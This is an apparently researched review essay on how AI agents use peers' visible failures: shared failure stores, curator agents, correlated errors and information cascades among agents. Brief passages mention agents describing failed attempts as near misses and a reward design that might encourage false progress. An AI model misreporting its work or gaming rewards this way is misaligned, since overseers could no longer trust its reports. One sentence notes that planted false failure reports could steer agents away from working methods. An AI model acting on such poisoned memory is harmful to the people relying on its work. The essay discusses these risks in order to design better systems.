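# How AI agents should learn from other agents' visible mistakes

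## What agents can see of each other's failures, and what a failure proves

An AI agent is a system, usually built on a large language model, that uses tools to carry out a task, for example by running commands, editing files, searching the web or sending messages. Developers increasingly put several agents in a shared environment, such as a code repository, a message board, a memory store or the transcript of a debate, where an agent can see what its peers do. A peer here is another agent in the same environment that has no authority over the first. This allows what economists call social learning, which *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) defines as updating one's beliefs by observing what others do, observing the results, or talking with them. A peer's success is easier to learn from than its failure, because a success shows at least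 that the task can be done. A failure has more possible explanations, and an agent that misjudges the cause may repeat the mistake or give up on a method that would have worked.

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini) describes a project at the AI company Anthropic in early 2026 in which 16 agents worked in a single repository to write a compiler, a program that turns source code into machine code. No agent directed the others. Each worked on its own copy of the code and pushed its changes to the common version. The agents never got their compiler to produce a small enough version of the 16-bit code that an ordinary PC needs when it starts to boot Linux. The compiler could produce correct 16-bit code by adding prefix bytes to its instructions, but the result was over 60 kilobytes, and Linux allows 32. If a new agent opens the repository and also needs 16-bit code,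 what it can learn from the failed attempt depends a good deal on the form in which it sees that attempt.

### Four kinds of visible signal

At the least, the new agent may see only its peer's choice, such as that the team dropped its own method and called GCC, an established compiler, for this one step. It then has to guess why. In the simplest model that Bikhchandani and colleagues review, people decide in turn whether to adopt or reject an option. Each person has a private hint about whether the option is good, correct with some probability p above one half, and sees what everyone before them chose. If the first person rejects the option, their hint must have been unfavorable, so an onlooker can treat it as if they had received it themselves. Later rejections may reveal nothing, since those people may have ignored their own hints and followed their predecessors. Economists call this an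 information cascade.

An agent learns more from seeing a peer's choice together with its outcome, such as both the prefix method and the 60 kilobytes. *From Solo to Social Learning* (Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques, 2026) describes an experiment built around this signal. Ten agents played a multi-armed bandit, in which players repeatedly choose among options ("arms") whose average payoffs they do not know. There were 25 arms and 100 rounds, and in each round an agent could look up which arm a peer had last pulled and what the peer had earned. Payoffs were noisy, so a good arm could easily give a single poor result. Outside the laboratory, outcomes also reach observers selectively. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, points out that the public record of attempts to speed up model training mostly contains ideas that worked, because people and agents who tried something else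 and failed left no trace there.

An agent may also see the raw trace, the full log of the attempt with each step of reasoning, each action and each response from the environment. In *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) keep these traces for later agents and label each one only as a success or a failure. The trace contains most of the relevant information, but it is long, and the label does not show which action caused the result. The last few steps may not show the cause either. *Failure as a Process* (2026) examined 1,794 annotated traces from command-line coding agents and found that failures typically begin early and often stay hidden until the agent can no longer recover.

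Finally, an agent may see a written lesson, a short statement that some agent or program has drawn from the attempt. *Shared Agent Knowledge Commons* (Wilson, 2026), a proposal for the developer Mozilla.ai, gives the example "Three.js r128 lacks CapsuleGeometry; use CylinderGeometry", which concerns one version of a graphics library. An entry in Wilson's scheme might include a tag for the library and version, the lesson in ordinary language, a confidence level, the number of agents that have confirmed it, and the contributor's identity. Lessons are attractive because they are quick to read. In the compiler case, the lesson might be "do not use prefix bytes for 16-bit code", which would help an agent that faces the same 32-kilobyte limit but mislead one that does not.

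Lee and colleagues tried to measure how often lessons mislead agents. They collected 355 cases in which an agent with stored lessons failed a task that it had solved three times out of three without them. A language model acting as judge traced 52% of these failures to a lesson the agent followed, and most often the lesson itself was wrong. On the two benchmarks where the researchers tested them separately, agents scored higher with lessons from failures alone than with lessons from successes alone. But lessons from failures also made the agent fail more of the tasks it could already solve. On PlanCraft, a test of crafting in the game Minecraft, it failed 9.3% of them, which fell to 7.1% when it could open the underlying traces. On ScienceWorld, the other benchmark, opening the traces lowered the rate only from 9.4% to 8.9%. These rates need some caution because agents' results vary between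 runs anyway. When rerun with no memory at all, the agent failed 9.7% of the tasks it usually solved, averaged over the study's eight test suites.

None of these signals reaches a peer automatically. In *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)* (Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues, 2026), groups of five agents had private workspaces and a shared message board, and each agent had to predict the outputs of eight hidden mathematical functions. An agent could see a peer's observations only if the peer posted them and the agent opened the board. The prompt mentioned the board but didn't tell agents to use it. When all five agents had the same eight functions, groups built on GPT-6 Astra posted about 35 messages per run. Groups built on Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 or Opus 5.5 posted none, so all five agents could have made the same error without any of them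 knowing.

### How an agent learns by reading

An agent can learn from a peer's failure without any change to its underlying model. Training sets a language model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to text, and in all the systems described so far the weights stay fixed while the agent works. The context changes instead, which is the text the model is given when it produces its next step. A sentence about a failed attempt may change the model's next action, but only while that sentence is in the context. Researchers call this in-context learning. The skill files that agents copied from one another in a second experiment by Jha and colleagues work the same way. They are written procedures that an agent reads when it takes on a task, and agents can revise them and pass them on without changing the model.

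The text can reach the agent in several ways. A designer may put it in the agent's first message, as Lee and colleagues do with every lesson in their store, which makes the prompt grow as the memory does. The memory system may search for entries that resemble the current task and insert only those. Or the agent may open a file or query a database itself. Carlini's agents depended heavily on files because each new session began in a fresh workspace with no memory of earlier ones. Carlini therefore instructed the agents to maintain progress notes, and an agent stuck on a bug would often keep a running document of approaches that had failed. The next agent knew of those attempts only from that document.

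### What a failure proves

A peer may fail because its approach is bad, because it carried out a good approach badly, or because its circumstances differed from those of the agent reading about the failure.

The PlanCraft runs of Lee and colleagues include an example of a good approach executed badly. A lesson drawn from a failed run ruled out a crafting procedure that works. An agent that had only the lessons followed it and failed. Another agent that could also read the traces found a successful run that used the procedure, corrected the lesson and completed the task. Differing circumstances are, if anything, harder to spot, because the outward sign of trouble can be the same. *Sentry* (2026), which proposes a method for helping agents recover from failures, gives an example from a simulated shopping site. In one task, the message "page unchanged" meant that the agent was stuck, but in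 another it appeared after the agent had correctly selected a product option.

In public software projects, many visible failures have little to do with the quality of the approach. Coding agents submit their work there as pull requests, proposed changes that a project's maintainers can merge or close. Alam, Mondal and Roy (2026), in *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?*, read 326 bug fixes by agents that had been closed without merging. Another pull request had already solved the problem in 22.1% of cases, tests failed in 18.1%, the fix was wrong or incomplete in 15.3%, and the project's automation closed the request for inactivity in 9.2%. Ehsani, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, sampled 600 rejected requests of all kinds and found that 38% had received no meaningful human attention, while reviewers faulted the implementation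 as incorrect in 3%. Both studies draw on the same dataset, so they are not independent confirmations. The reasons also varied by agent. In Alam and colleagues' sample, failing tests explained 50 of the 91 closed requests from OpenAI's Codex, whereas 27 of the 50 from another agent, Devin, had become inactive.

How far, then, should one failure lower an agent's confidence in an approach? Bayes' rule gives the answer, and it is easiest to use in terms of odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

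odds after the failure = odds before × P(failure if the approach works) ÷ P(failure if it does not)

Suppose an agent is 70% confident that an approach works, then sees a competent peer try it and fail. Suppose also that such a peer fails 30% of the time with a working approach and 95% of the time with a bad one. These figures are invented but plausible. The starting odds are 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.33. The failure multiplies them by 0.30 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.32, which leaves odds of 0.74 and a probability of 0.74 ÷ 1.74, or about 0.42. The approach is now slightly less likely to work than not, but the failure hasn't refuted it, and it may still be the best thing to try if the alternatives are poor.

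The multiplier reflects everything the agent knows about how the failure happened. If the peer had been weak, failing 80% of the time even with a working approach, its failure would have lowered belief only to 0.66. If the trace shows that the peer mistyped a file name, an error just as likely with a good approach as with a bad one, the multiplier is 1 and belief stays at 0.7. Doubt about whether the peer's circumstances were relevant also weakens the evidence. If there is an even chance that the peer's setting was too different for its result to apply to the agent's, and failures are equally common in both kinds of setting, belief falls to 0.56, halfway between 0.7 and 0.42. An agent that sees only the peer's choice, or only a label saying it failed, can't make any of these corrections.

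Suppose a second peer tries the same approach and also fails. The two failures are independent if, once we know whether the approach works, one makes the other no more likely. In that case the same multiplier applies again, and the odds fall from 0.74 to 0.23. Belief falls to about 0.19, at which point most agents would sensibly move on. But if the second peer made the same mistake as the first for the same reason, then given the first failure, the second was bound to happen whether or not the approach was sound. The second failure's multiplier is therefore 1, and belief stays at 0.42, even after ten more failures of that kind.

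Real cases lie somewhere between. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for the chance that two models err together. When both have the same error rate p, it is

P(both fail) = p² + ρ·p(1 − p)

where ρ, the correlation between their errors, is 0 for independent errors and 1 for errors that always coincide. Their own measurements concern pairs of models that judge the same false claims, with the verdicts read from the models' internal activity by one type of probe. Pairs from the same family of models had an average correlation of 0.36, and pairs from different families 0.26. There is no guarantee that coding failures behave alike, but if one borrows these values for the worked example, and applies them whether or not the approach works, two failures bring belief down to about 0.30 and 0.27 respectively. That is well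 short of the 0.19 that independence would justify, and choosing a peer from a different family recovers only a little of the difference.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeats a 1986 experiment that tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Coding agents using various models and three programming languages each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to authorise the launch of a missile interceptor. The 48 acceptable versions were then run on a million random inputs. Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Much of the overlap came from one geometry mistake. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs computed the circle that passes through all three, which is not always the smallest circle that contains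 them. This mistake recurred across languages and across agents from different companies. Yet 27 of the 48 versions never failed, so an observer who saw several of the faulty ones and simply counted them might have concluded that the task was beyond coding agents. The failures overlapped only partly, so having three versions vote on each answer reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

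This overlap is probably common among agents. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often agree even when both are wrong, especially if they share a developer or an architecture, or are both accurate overall. The last finding suggests that progress alone will not remove the problem. Agents that run on the same model are even more alike. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes its agents as "low variance": in one experiment, 18 of 30 gave their code branch the same name, and in another, agents that had picked similar projects ran into similar failures even though they could talk to each other. When Carlini's 16 agents began to compile the Linux kernel, they all hit the same bug, and each fixed it and overwrote the others' changes. Reports of that bug from all 16 would have given roughly as much information as a report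 from one.

Designers have proposed different ways to handle failures, which are easy to misread. One is to keep a failure record, a stored account of each attempt that did not work, and let every agent read it so that agents don't have to rediscover the same failure. Another is to keep agents independent, at least until each has tried something for itself, so that their failures count as separate evidence and good options get a fair trial. A third approach is to store failures but show each one only to agents whose situation it fits. All of these approaches carry a security risk, because an agent that learns by reading can also learn from a planted failure, a false report that someone has written to steer it away from an approach that works.

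## The case for recording every failure where all agents can read it

Supporters of a common failure record argue first that agents without one repeat each other's work. An agent that runs into an undocumented quirk in some software spends time and computing power working out what went wrong, then usually loses what it learned when its session ends. The next agent has to work it out again. Stack Overflow (2026), which runs a question-and-answer site for programmers, calls this the "Ephemeral Intelligence Gap" and gives the example of an agent in San Francisco that spends 20 minutes on a problem that an agent in London solved five minutes earlier. Wilson describes the same waste in the proposal for Mozilla.ai, and adds that where agents do have a shared memory, it tends to belong to a single vendor, so other companies' agents don't benefit from it.

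A record of successes alone would leave out most of this knowledge. *AgentX* (2026) describes a system of agents that improves recommendations in the Chinese video app Kuaishou. In three weeks it turned 374 ideas into 10 changes fit for launch. If the system had stored only those ten, nothing would have stopped a later agent from proposing any of the other 364 again. A success-only record also makes methods look more reliable than they are. If it contains two successful uses of a method, a reader can't tell whether the method worked both times it was tried or twice in forty attempts. The Kuaishou system therefore records failed experiments too, and the agent that proposes new ideas draws on past experiments.

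Human science has the same problem. Researchers earn little credit for failed experiments, so knowledge of what does not work survives mainly as informal know-how inside laboratories, as Wang (2026) points out in *Negative Knowledge as Failure-aware Shared Memory for AutoResearch*. Wang thinks agents can avoid this because they don't need credit, so a designer can assign one agent to document failures and another to look for results. Wang prefers to split the work because rewarding one agent for both positive and negative findings would make the reward less clear, while rewarding it only for positive findings might encourage false progress.

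### Two working stores

Mozilla.ai turned Wilson's proposal into cq, an open-source prototype that developers can add to coding agents such as Claude Code. The launch post, *cq* (2026), uses the example of a payments service that has received too many requests. The service returns code 200, which normally signals success, and puts the error in the response body. An agent that checks only the code will treat the request as successful.

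Wilson describes what should happen when a developer asks an agent to connect a program to such a service. Instructions installed with cq tell the agent to consult the store before it works with an unfamiliar interface, so it sends a query tagged with the subject and the programming language. The software searches the agent's own store, then its organisation's, then a public one, and returns the best matches. Each entry has a short summary, a fuller explanation and an action to take, which here is to check the service's reply for an error field before treating it as a success. The agent can then allow for the quirk before it writes any code.

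If the agent meets a problem that the store does not cover, it proposes a new entry. The entry goes into the agent's own store at once, but a person has to approve it before it reaches the rest of the organisation. Later agents confirm the entry if it works for them, or flag it as wrong or out of date. In Wilson's example, confidence in an entry starts to fall after 90 days without confirmation, because software changes and the entry may no longer apply. A separate command makes the agent review the whole session, including abandoned attempts, for lessons it missed while it was busy, and draft entries for the developer to accept or dismiss.

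Stack Overflow for Agents, which the company released in beta in June 2026, follows a similar cycle. An agent searches before it starts work or when it gets stuck. If it finds nothing useful and solves the problem itself, it drafts a post and shows it to the person directing it before publishing. Agents can record failures in two kinds of post. A "Question" describes an unsolved problem and what the agent has already tried. A "TIL" ("today I learned") explains how an agent solved a problem, including its failed attempts and the root cause.

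After trying the advice, agents report whether it worked, under what conditions, and what they had to change. Stack Overflow awards reputation for these reports but not for writing posts. *sofa* (2026), Stack Overflow's instruction file for agents, separates these reports from votes. An agent may vote on a post after only reading it, but should verify one only after applying the advice and observing the result. The distinction is sensible because many agents can find a post plausible without any of them having tested it.

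Neither store holds every failure. According to Stack Overflow's *sofa-contribute* (2026), the instructions for an agent that has just finished a task, most sessions produce nothing worth sharing. The public part of cq is also smaller than planned. Agents can read the common pool in the hosted version announced in *cq exchange*, but Mozilla.ai has so far supplied the entries itself. The launch announcements for the two services give no measurement of how many repeated failures the services prevent. Wilson's estimate that the payments entry would save an agent about 12,000 tokens (the small units of text that models process) and four minutes is an illustration, as is the figure of 847 agents said to have confirmed it.

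### A curator that writes up failures

Wang tested the idea in an experiment. After an agent fails at a task, a separate agent, the curator, reads the material from the attempt, such as the code, its output and any notes. The curator condenses this into one record of what the agent tried, what happened, why it failed and what to try instead. Wang separates the two roles because the agent that failed may describe its attempt as a near miss, while the curator sees only the material.

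The curator also has to classify the failure using fixed lists. One list separates a faulty implementation from a faulty method. Another covers whether the failure is local, general or confined to certain conditions. The remaining fields cover how conclusive the failure was, how risky it would be to ignore it, and whether the next agent should retry, change the method, narrow its claim or give up on the route. A plain "failed" label contains none of this. The curator can still choose the wrong category, since it has only what was left from one attempt to go on.

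The next agent receives the whole bank of records, which Wang keeps short enough to fit into the agent's context. Before proposing anything, the agent must mark each record as adopted or rejected and give a reason that refers to the specific failure. This makes it harder to skip the records, as agents with optional notes sometimes do, and lets a person check the agent's reasoning afterwards. When the new attempt ends, the curator records it too.

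Wang first tried this with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 38 tasks from ScienceAgentBench, a set of coding problems taken from published research. The comparison included self-debugging, in which the agent gets its previous code and error output back unedited and tries again, for up to three rounds.

| What the agent had to work with | Tasks solved (of 38) | Pass rate | Length of that material | Median tokens per task, all steps |
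|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (first attempt) | 12 | 31.6% | none | not given |
| Nothing (plain retry) | 12 | 31.6% | none | not given |
| One record of one failed attempt | 14 | 36.8% | 296 tokens | about 53,000 |
| Raw feedback, three rounds of self-debugging | 17 | 44.7% | 1,109 tokens | about 56,000 |
| One record distilled from three failed rounds | 18 | 47.4% | 795 tokens | about 101,000 |

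A single record therefore gained two tasks over a plain retry. Wang stresses that the records are much shorter than raw feedback. That is true of the text the next agent reads, but writing and using one record took about as many tokens in total as three rounds of self-debugging and solved three fewer tasks. The distilled record beat self-debugging by one task, but it used nearly twice the tokens and gave the agent a fourth attempt. No condition tested a fourth round of self-debugging, so the extra task may be due as much to the additional attempt as to the record. With 38 tasks, differences of one or two could also easily be chance.

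A failure record is more likely to save tokens overall if several agents use it. Wang's totals imply that one attempt uses roughly 17,000 tokens, and the curator needs about 19,000 to write up a single failure. The record therefore saves tokens once it has spared later agents slightly more than one failed attempt. This is the strongest efficiency argument for sharing, but this experiment could not test it because each record served only one retry.

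One of the tasks does show what a good record can add. An agent had to predict one person's brain signals from another's. It built a neural network that ran out of time. It tried to fix this within the same approach, first by changing the training settings and then by shrinking the network, but both attempts also ran out of time. The curator saw that all three attempts had failed because this type of network was too slow on the available processor, and it suggested a simple linear regression for each signal channel instead. The next agent did this and passed.

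Wang's other experiment comes closer to the intended use, because the records came from different tasks than the ones agents were tested on. Agents simulated a recently introduced pair of equations in which a current and a wave influence each other. A round of stress tests on these equations and some simpler relatives produced 58 records, 43 of them about failures. Agents then took on three new research questions, with up to three rounds for each. They solved none of the three without the bank, one with only the positive records, and all three with only the negative records. Adding the positive records to the negative ones did not change the score. Wang suggests that this is because a method that works on a simpler equation often fails on the full pair, and the negative records show where it fails.

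Three tasks are very few, and the negative bank was almost three times the size of the positive one. At least one failure record also included a fix. In the task where a steep front of water catches up with a solitary wave, the agent stabilised its simulation by adding viscosity, a damping term, using a value that the record listed as having already worked on the same starting front. Wang acknowledges this and argues that a record should name a replacement as well as a dead end. That is probably good design, but it means the three-out-of-three result does not show what agents can learn from failure alone.

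The bank was less reliable when Wang moved it to a different pair of equations. Of four new tasks, agents solved none without records, two with the old bank and three with a bank built for the new equations. On one task, the old bank led an agent to a method that suited the old equations but had the opposite of the intended damping effect in the new ones. Agents with both banks also solved three tasks, but failed one that agents with only the old bank had solved. One result per combination is weak evidence, but it is a reason to be wary of assuming that extra records can only help.

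### Counting repeated failures

Other designers record how often a failure recurs. *SearchOS-V1* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which up to eight agents at a time search the web and fill in tables of facts. When a search fails, an agent may try nearly the same search again, and other agents may repeat it too. SearchOS therefore keeps a shared failure memory. Each entry contains the type of failure, a signature that identifies it within the task, advice on what to do instead, how many times it has happened and when it last happened. The entries cover failures such as useless queries, inaccessible sources and rejected claims.

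When a new failure matches an existing entry, the system raises the count and strengthens the instruction not to retry. Software that monitors the agents can update the memory directly, so failures can be recorded even if an agent forgets to report them. Each agent receives only the entries relevant to its role, and lessons from a failed run can go into the memory for related tasks.

A high count of failures is weaker evidence when the failures are not independent, for example when several copies of one model phrased a query in the same unhelpful way. To account for this, Wilson lists the number of contributing organisations separately from the number of confirmations in cq's format, reasoning that three confirmations from three organisations may deserve more confidence than 800 from two. The SearchOS count doesn't make this distinction.

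SearchOS outperformed the five systems that Zhang and colleagues compared it with. On WideSearch, a test of large-scale fact collection, it scored 80.3 on a measure that combines the accuracy and completeness of individual table cells, and the next best system scored 76.0. In the paper's main text, the researchers separately tested the table design, the agent scheduling and a library of search skills. None of these tests removed the failure memory, so its share of the improvement is unknown.

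### Do failures teach less than successes?

The main objection to recording every failure is that agents learn less from a failure, which rules out one approach, than from a success, which supplies one that works. Two studies from 2026 seem to reach opposite conclusions on this.

In *Experiential Reflective Learning for Self-Improving LLM Agents*, Allard, Teinturier and colleagues (2026) had an agent write a lesson after every task, once it knew whether it had succeeded. Each lesson contains a short analysis, a situation to watch for and an action to take. For example, the agent failed at rescheduling an event when it created the new event but left the old one in the calendar. Later it had the slightly different task of replacing several wine tastings. With the lesson from the earlier failure in its context, it created each replacement and then deleted the original.

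The researchers used Gaia2, a simulated phone with 12 applications. The agent collected lessons in eight simulated worlds and then worked in two others, which had the same applications but different contacts, files and events. For each new task, a language model picked the 20 most relevant lessons. The test had 28 search tasks, which required finding information, and 48 execution tasks, which required a series of actions. The researchers ran each task three times.

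| Lessons available | Search tasks | Execution tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.6% | 43.1% |
| From failures and successes | 60.7% | 51.4% |
| From failures only | 67.9% | 50.0% |
| From successes only | 47.6% | 52.1% |

Allard and colleagues conclude that failures help with search by eliminating poor strategies, and that successes help with execution by reinforcing sequences of actions that work. The gap on search is large enough to support the first claim well, at least for a test this small. On execution, however, the difference between 52.1% and 50.0% is only three successful runs out of 144 (75 against 72). A fairer conclusion is that failure lessons helped with both kinds of task, while success lessons helped with only one. Lee and colleagues had also found failure lessons more useful on the two benchmarks where they compared them with success lessons.

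Zhao, Zhang and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (October 2026). They gave each agent a series of tasks that its model had already failed three times out of three, and let it learn only from further failures. The agent was never told whether an attempt had failed. After each update, it retried the tasks that the update was based on and solved some of them. On tasks it had not seen before, its performance barely improved and sometimes got worse. This held across three methods of storing experience, ten models and four simulated environments, and also in a longer series of 800 tasks.

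One problem was that the agents misread their failures. Zhao and colleagues checked the stored lessons by hand and found that Qwen3.5-27B, using a memory system in a simulated household, identified the wrong cause in 46.5% of its updates and treated an action that had contributed to the failure as good practice in 41.3%. For the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol, with a different storage method, the figures were 31.0% and 21.2%. Other lessons left out the conditions under which they applied. For example, "go back before a new search" became "always go back from a results page". Shared lessons can also spread unwanted behaviour from one agent to others. Even correct lessons did not transfer well. In four of the five set-ups, agents given only lessons the researchers had verified did no better on new tasks than agents given none.

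One difference between the studies is that Allard's agent knew the outcome of each task. When Allard and colleagues withheld it, the agent judged its own success correctly only 70% of the time, and its average across the two kinds of task fell from 56.1% to 51.2%. The average without lessons was 48.3%, so more than half of the lessons' benefit disappeared. Knowing the outcome cannot be the whole explanation, because Zhao and colleagues also tried revealing outcomes to their agents and saw only limited gains on new tasks.

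The difficulty of the tasks probably explains more of the disagreement. Allard's agent could already complete about half of its tasks, and many of its failures were slips, like the forgotten calendar event. Lessons mainly made it more consistent. The share of tasks it solved in all three runs rose by 8.3 percentage points for execution and 10.6 for search, while the share it solved at least once rose less. Zhao's agents learned from tasks they had repeatedly failed. Reminding an agent of a step it knows how to perform is much easier than teaching it an ability it lacks, and a log of failed attempts may not demonstrate that ability.

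The two groups' findings are also closer on the one benchmark family they share, the customer service simulation τ²-bench. There, Allard's lessons from failures and successes raised the success rate only from 36.7% to 38.0%, and slightly lowered it on telecoms tasks. Those tasks combine smaller problems in so many ways that Allard and colleagues suspect a stored lesson seldom matches a new task.

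Zhao and colleagues found that successful attempts improved performance on new tasks far more than failures did, and more than extra feedback about failures. This is the best evidence for the objection, but the successes came from tasks the model had solved in all three attempts, and the failures from tasks it had failed in all three. Some of the difference may therefore come from how hard the original tasks were, rather than from whether the agent learned from successes or failures.

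Another complication is that the agents adding to a shared store have also read it. Allard and colleagues tested a version in which the agent used its lessons while still gathering more. It did better during that stage, but its final lessons were less useful on new tasks, with an average success rate of 50.7% instead of 56.1%. The researchers suggest that an agent with guidance makes fewer and narrower mistakes, so its lessons miss the naive errors a newcomer is likely to make. If they are right, the early entries in a store are worth keeping even after the agents that wrote them no longer need them.

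The failure to generalise matters less for the services described above, because an agent that queries cq about a payments service often faces exactly the fault that another agent met. The retried tasks in Zhao's study suggest that a failure can help in that situation. The case for recording every failure is weaker when the next agent has a different task. It then seems wiser to store the failure with something that worked, as Wang's curator tried to do and as a TIL post does once an agent has found the solution.

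## The case for keeping agents independent

The stores and curators described above all give an agent more to read about its peers' attempts. The opposing view is that agents should not see each other's attempts, at least until each has reached its own judgment. Its supporters can accept that a failure record saves work. But they argue that several agents are more reliable than one only if they make different mistakes, which tend to cancel out when someone counts the verdicts, and that agents may start to make the same mistakes if they can see each other's verdicts.

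Keeping agents independent can make their majority judgment much more accurate, even if no individual agent gets better at judging. Suppose each agent judges correctly 70% of the time whether an approach works, and the agents' errors are independent. A majority of three agents is then right 78% of the time, a majority of 11 is right 92% of the time, and a majority of 101 is wrong in about one case in 77,000.

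### How a cascade forms

*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) and *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) separately show how a group can lose this benefit even when every member reasons perfectly. The second paper contains the adopt-or-reject model sketched earlier. Before anyone acts, the option is as likely to be good as bad. Each agent has a private signal, such as the result of a quick test on its own machine, that is right with probability 0.7. It also sees every earlier choice, but not the signals behind those choices or their outcomes. An agent whose evidence is evenly balanced tosses a coin. Suppose the option is good.

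The first agent has only its own signal to go on, so it adopts with probability 0.7. The second agent can work out the first one's signal from its choice. If its own signal agrees, it makes the same choice. If not, the two signals cancel exactly and it tosses a coin. After an adoption, the second agent therefore adopts with probability 0.7 + ½ × 0.3 = 0.85. After a rejection, it rejects with probability 0.3 + ½ × 0.7 = 0.65. That leaves three possible results:

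- both adopt: 0.7 × 0.85 = 0.595
- both reject: 0.3 × 0.65 = 0.195
- they differ: 0.7 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.21

Now suppose that both rejected the option and the third agent's own test came out well. Two rejections have probability 0.195 if the option is good and, by symmetry, 0.595 if it is bad, so the odds that it is good are 0.195 ÷ 0.595, or about 0.33. The agent's favourable signal multiplies these odds by 0.7 ÷ 0.3, which gives 0.76. This is still below 1, so the agent rejects the option despite its own evidence. The fourth agent knows that the third would have rejected the option either way, so it learns nothing from that choice and faces the same decision, as does every agent after it. In Bayes' rule, every rejection after the second therefore has a multiplier of 1. Even if the next hundred private tests all came out well, the agents would keep rejecting the option, and their choices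 would not reveal the results.

Two adoptions likewise start a correct cascade. If the first two agents choose differently, their signals cancel and the third agent decides as if it were the first. The chance that a group is still undecided after ten agents is 0.21⁵, or about 0.0004, so almost every group eventually enters a cascade. The share that enters a correct one is 0.595 ÷ (0.595 + 0.195), or 75.3%, and the other 24.7% permanently reject a good option.

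In their 2021 review, Bikhchandani and colleagues compare this result with two alternatives. An agent that can't observe its peers is right 70% of the time. If agents could see each other's signals as well as their choices, the group's belief would come arbitrarily close to the truth. When agents see only choices, late agents are right 75.3% of the time, a gain of less than a fifth of the possible improvement. The review shows that this fraction stays below half however accurate the signals are.

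In a starker example from Banerjee, a hundred people must choose between two restaurants, and they all start out thinking there is a 51% chance that A is the better one. Ninety-nine of them then receive a signal in favour of B, but the one person whose signal favours A chooses first. The second person's signal cancels the first's, so the second person goes with the initial preference and chooses A, and everyone else does the same. If the second person had followed their own signal, the third would have chosen B, and so would everybody after them. Banerjee calls the harm that people do to later choosers by joining the crowd a "herd externality".

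Banerjee's full model is closer to a search for a method that works, because there are very many options and only one is right. If people chose alone, a large enough group would certainly include someone who found it. If they can see each other's choices, there is some chance that nobody ever picks it, and that chance does not fall to zero however large the group becomes. This is a serious problem for AI agents, because only one agent needs to find a working method for the others to copy it.

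People seem to treat visible rejections as a sign of poor quality. The 2021 review cites research on transplant queues in which patients turned down good kidneys because earlier patients had refused them. The 1992 paper gives the example of a referee who learns that two other journals have rejected a manuscript.

### How much independence a group needs

None of this implies that agents should never see each other's choices. Fairly small changes to the rules make wrong cascades much rarer, as the same arithmetic shows:

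| How the group decides | Chance that it settles on the wrong choice |
|---|---|
| One agent, alone | 30% |
| In turn, with a coin toss when the evidence is balanced | 24.7% |
| In turn, but agents follow their own signal when the evidence is balanced | 15.5% |
| In turn, but agents follow their own signal until one choice leads by three | 7.3% |
| The first 11 agents choose alone, then everyone sees all choices | 6.8% |
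| Majority vote of 101 agents that choose alone | about 0.001% |

An agent that waits for a lead of three makes a mistake from its own point of view, since a lead of two is already better evidence than its own signal. The group gains from the mistake because the others can still learn something from the agent's choice. Bikhchandani and colleagues make this point about overconfident people, who rely too much on their own signals and so leave better information for everyone who chooses after them.

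The row with 11 agents follows Banerjee's suggestion that people who did not yet know their place in the queue might all agree to stop the first few from seeing anyone else's choice. Each of those 11 agents loses at most about five percentage points of accuracy, and every later agent gains about 18 points. Temporary independence therefore provides much of the benefit, at least if there are many later agents.

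The order of the agents matters too. Suppose the first agent's signal is known to be slightly more reliable than everyone else's. The second agent then follows the first even when its own signal disagrees, as does every later agent, and the group is right only slightly more than 70% of the time. So a developer who lets the strongest model publish its verdict first may get a worse group decision than one who uses equally reliable agents. The 2021 review notes that judges in the ancient Sanhedrin voted from most junior to most senior, and that some courts, including those of the US Navy, still do something similar.

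A wrong cascade is also easy to break, because it rests on about two signals however many agents have joined it. If someone publishes one new favourable test result, as reliable as any agent's private signal, the odds after two rejections rise from 0.33 to 0.76. An agent whose own signal is favourable then has odds of 1.78 and adopts the option. Publishing one good test may therefore take fewer resources than keeping agents independent.

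Supporters of failure records can reasonably object that cascades form because agents see choices without the evidence behind them. A record that includes what the agent observed is closer to the case where signals are visible and the group ends up with the right answer. This objection is largely correct, so the cascade model counts mostly against bare labels, vote totals and remarks such as "we gave up on this". But visible signals help only if agents keep producing them. An agent that reads a warning and moves on never runs the test that might have contradicted it, and groups that see outcomes as well as choices can still drop a good option.

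### Language models in the music market

The best evidence on whether AI agents herd comes from a copy of a well-known experiment with people. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) describes the original, in which 14,341 participants could download songs by unknown bands. Some saw only the songs. Others joined one of several parallel "worlds" and also saw how often earlier participants there had downloaded each song. The worlds started identical, so large differences between them had to come from social influence. Visible counts made success more unequal and harder to predict, although the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well. *Leading the Herd astray* describes a follow-up with 12,207 participants, in which the researchers inverted the true popularity figures. The false popularity became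 real for most songs, but some of the best eventually recovered.

Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) ran a similar market with language models in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*. They generated 48 new songs so that the models were unlikely to know them from training. The agents saw titles and lyrics instead of hearing the songs. Each agent had a persona with an age, gender, country and two favourite genres. It picked four titles from the full list, read their lyrics, and said yes or no to recommending each one.

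For each of 13 models, the researchers created 17 worlds. In one, 1,440 agents chose songs without any information about the other agents. In eight "weak influence" worlds of 720 agents each, agents saw the songs in random order, each with its number of recommendations so far. In eight "strong influence" worlds of the same size, agents also saw the recommendation counts, but the songs were sorted from most to least recommended. The experiment used 168,480 agents in total.

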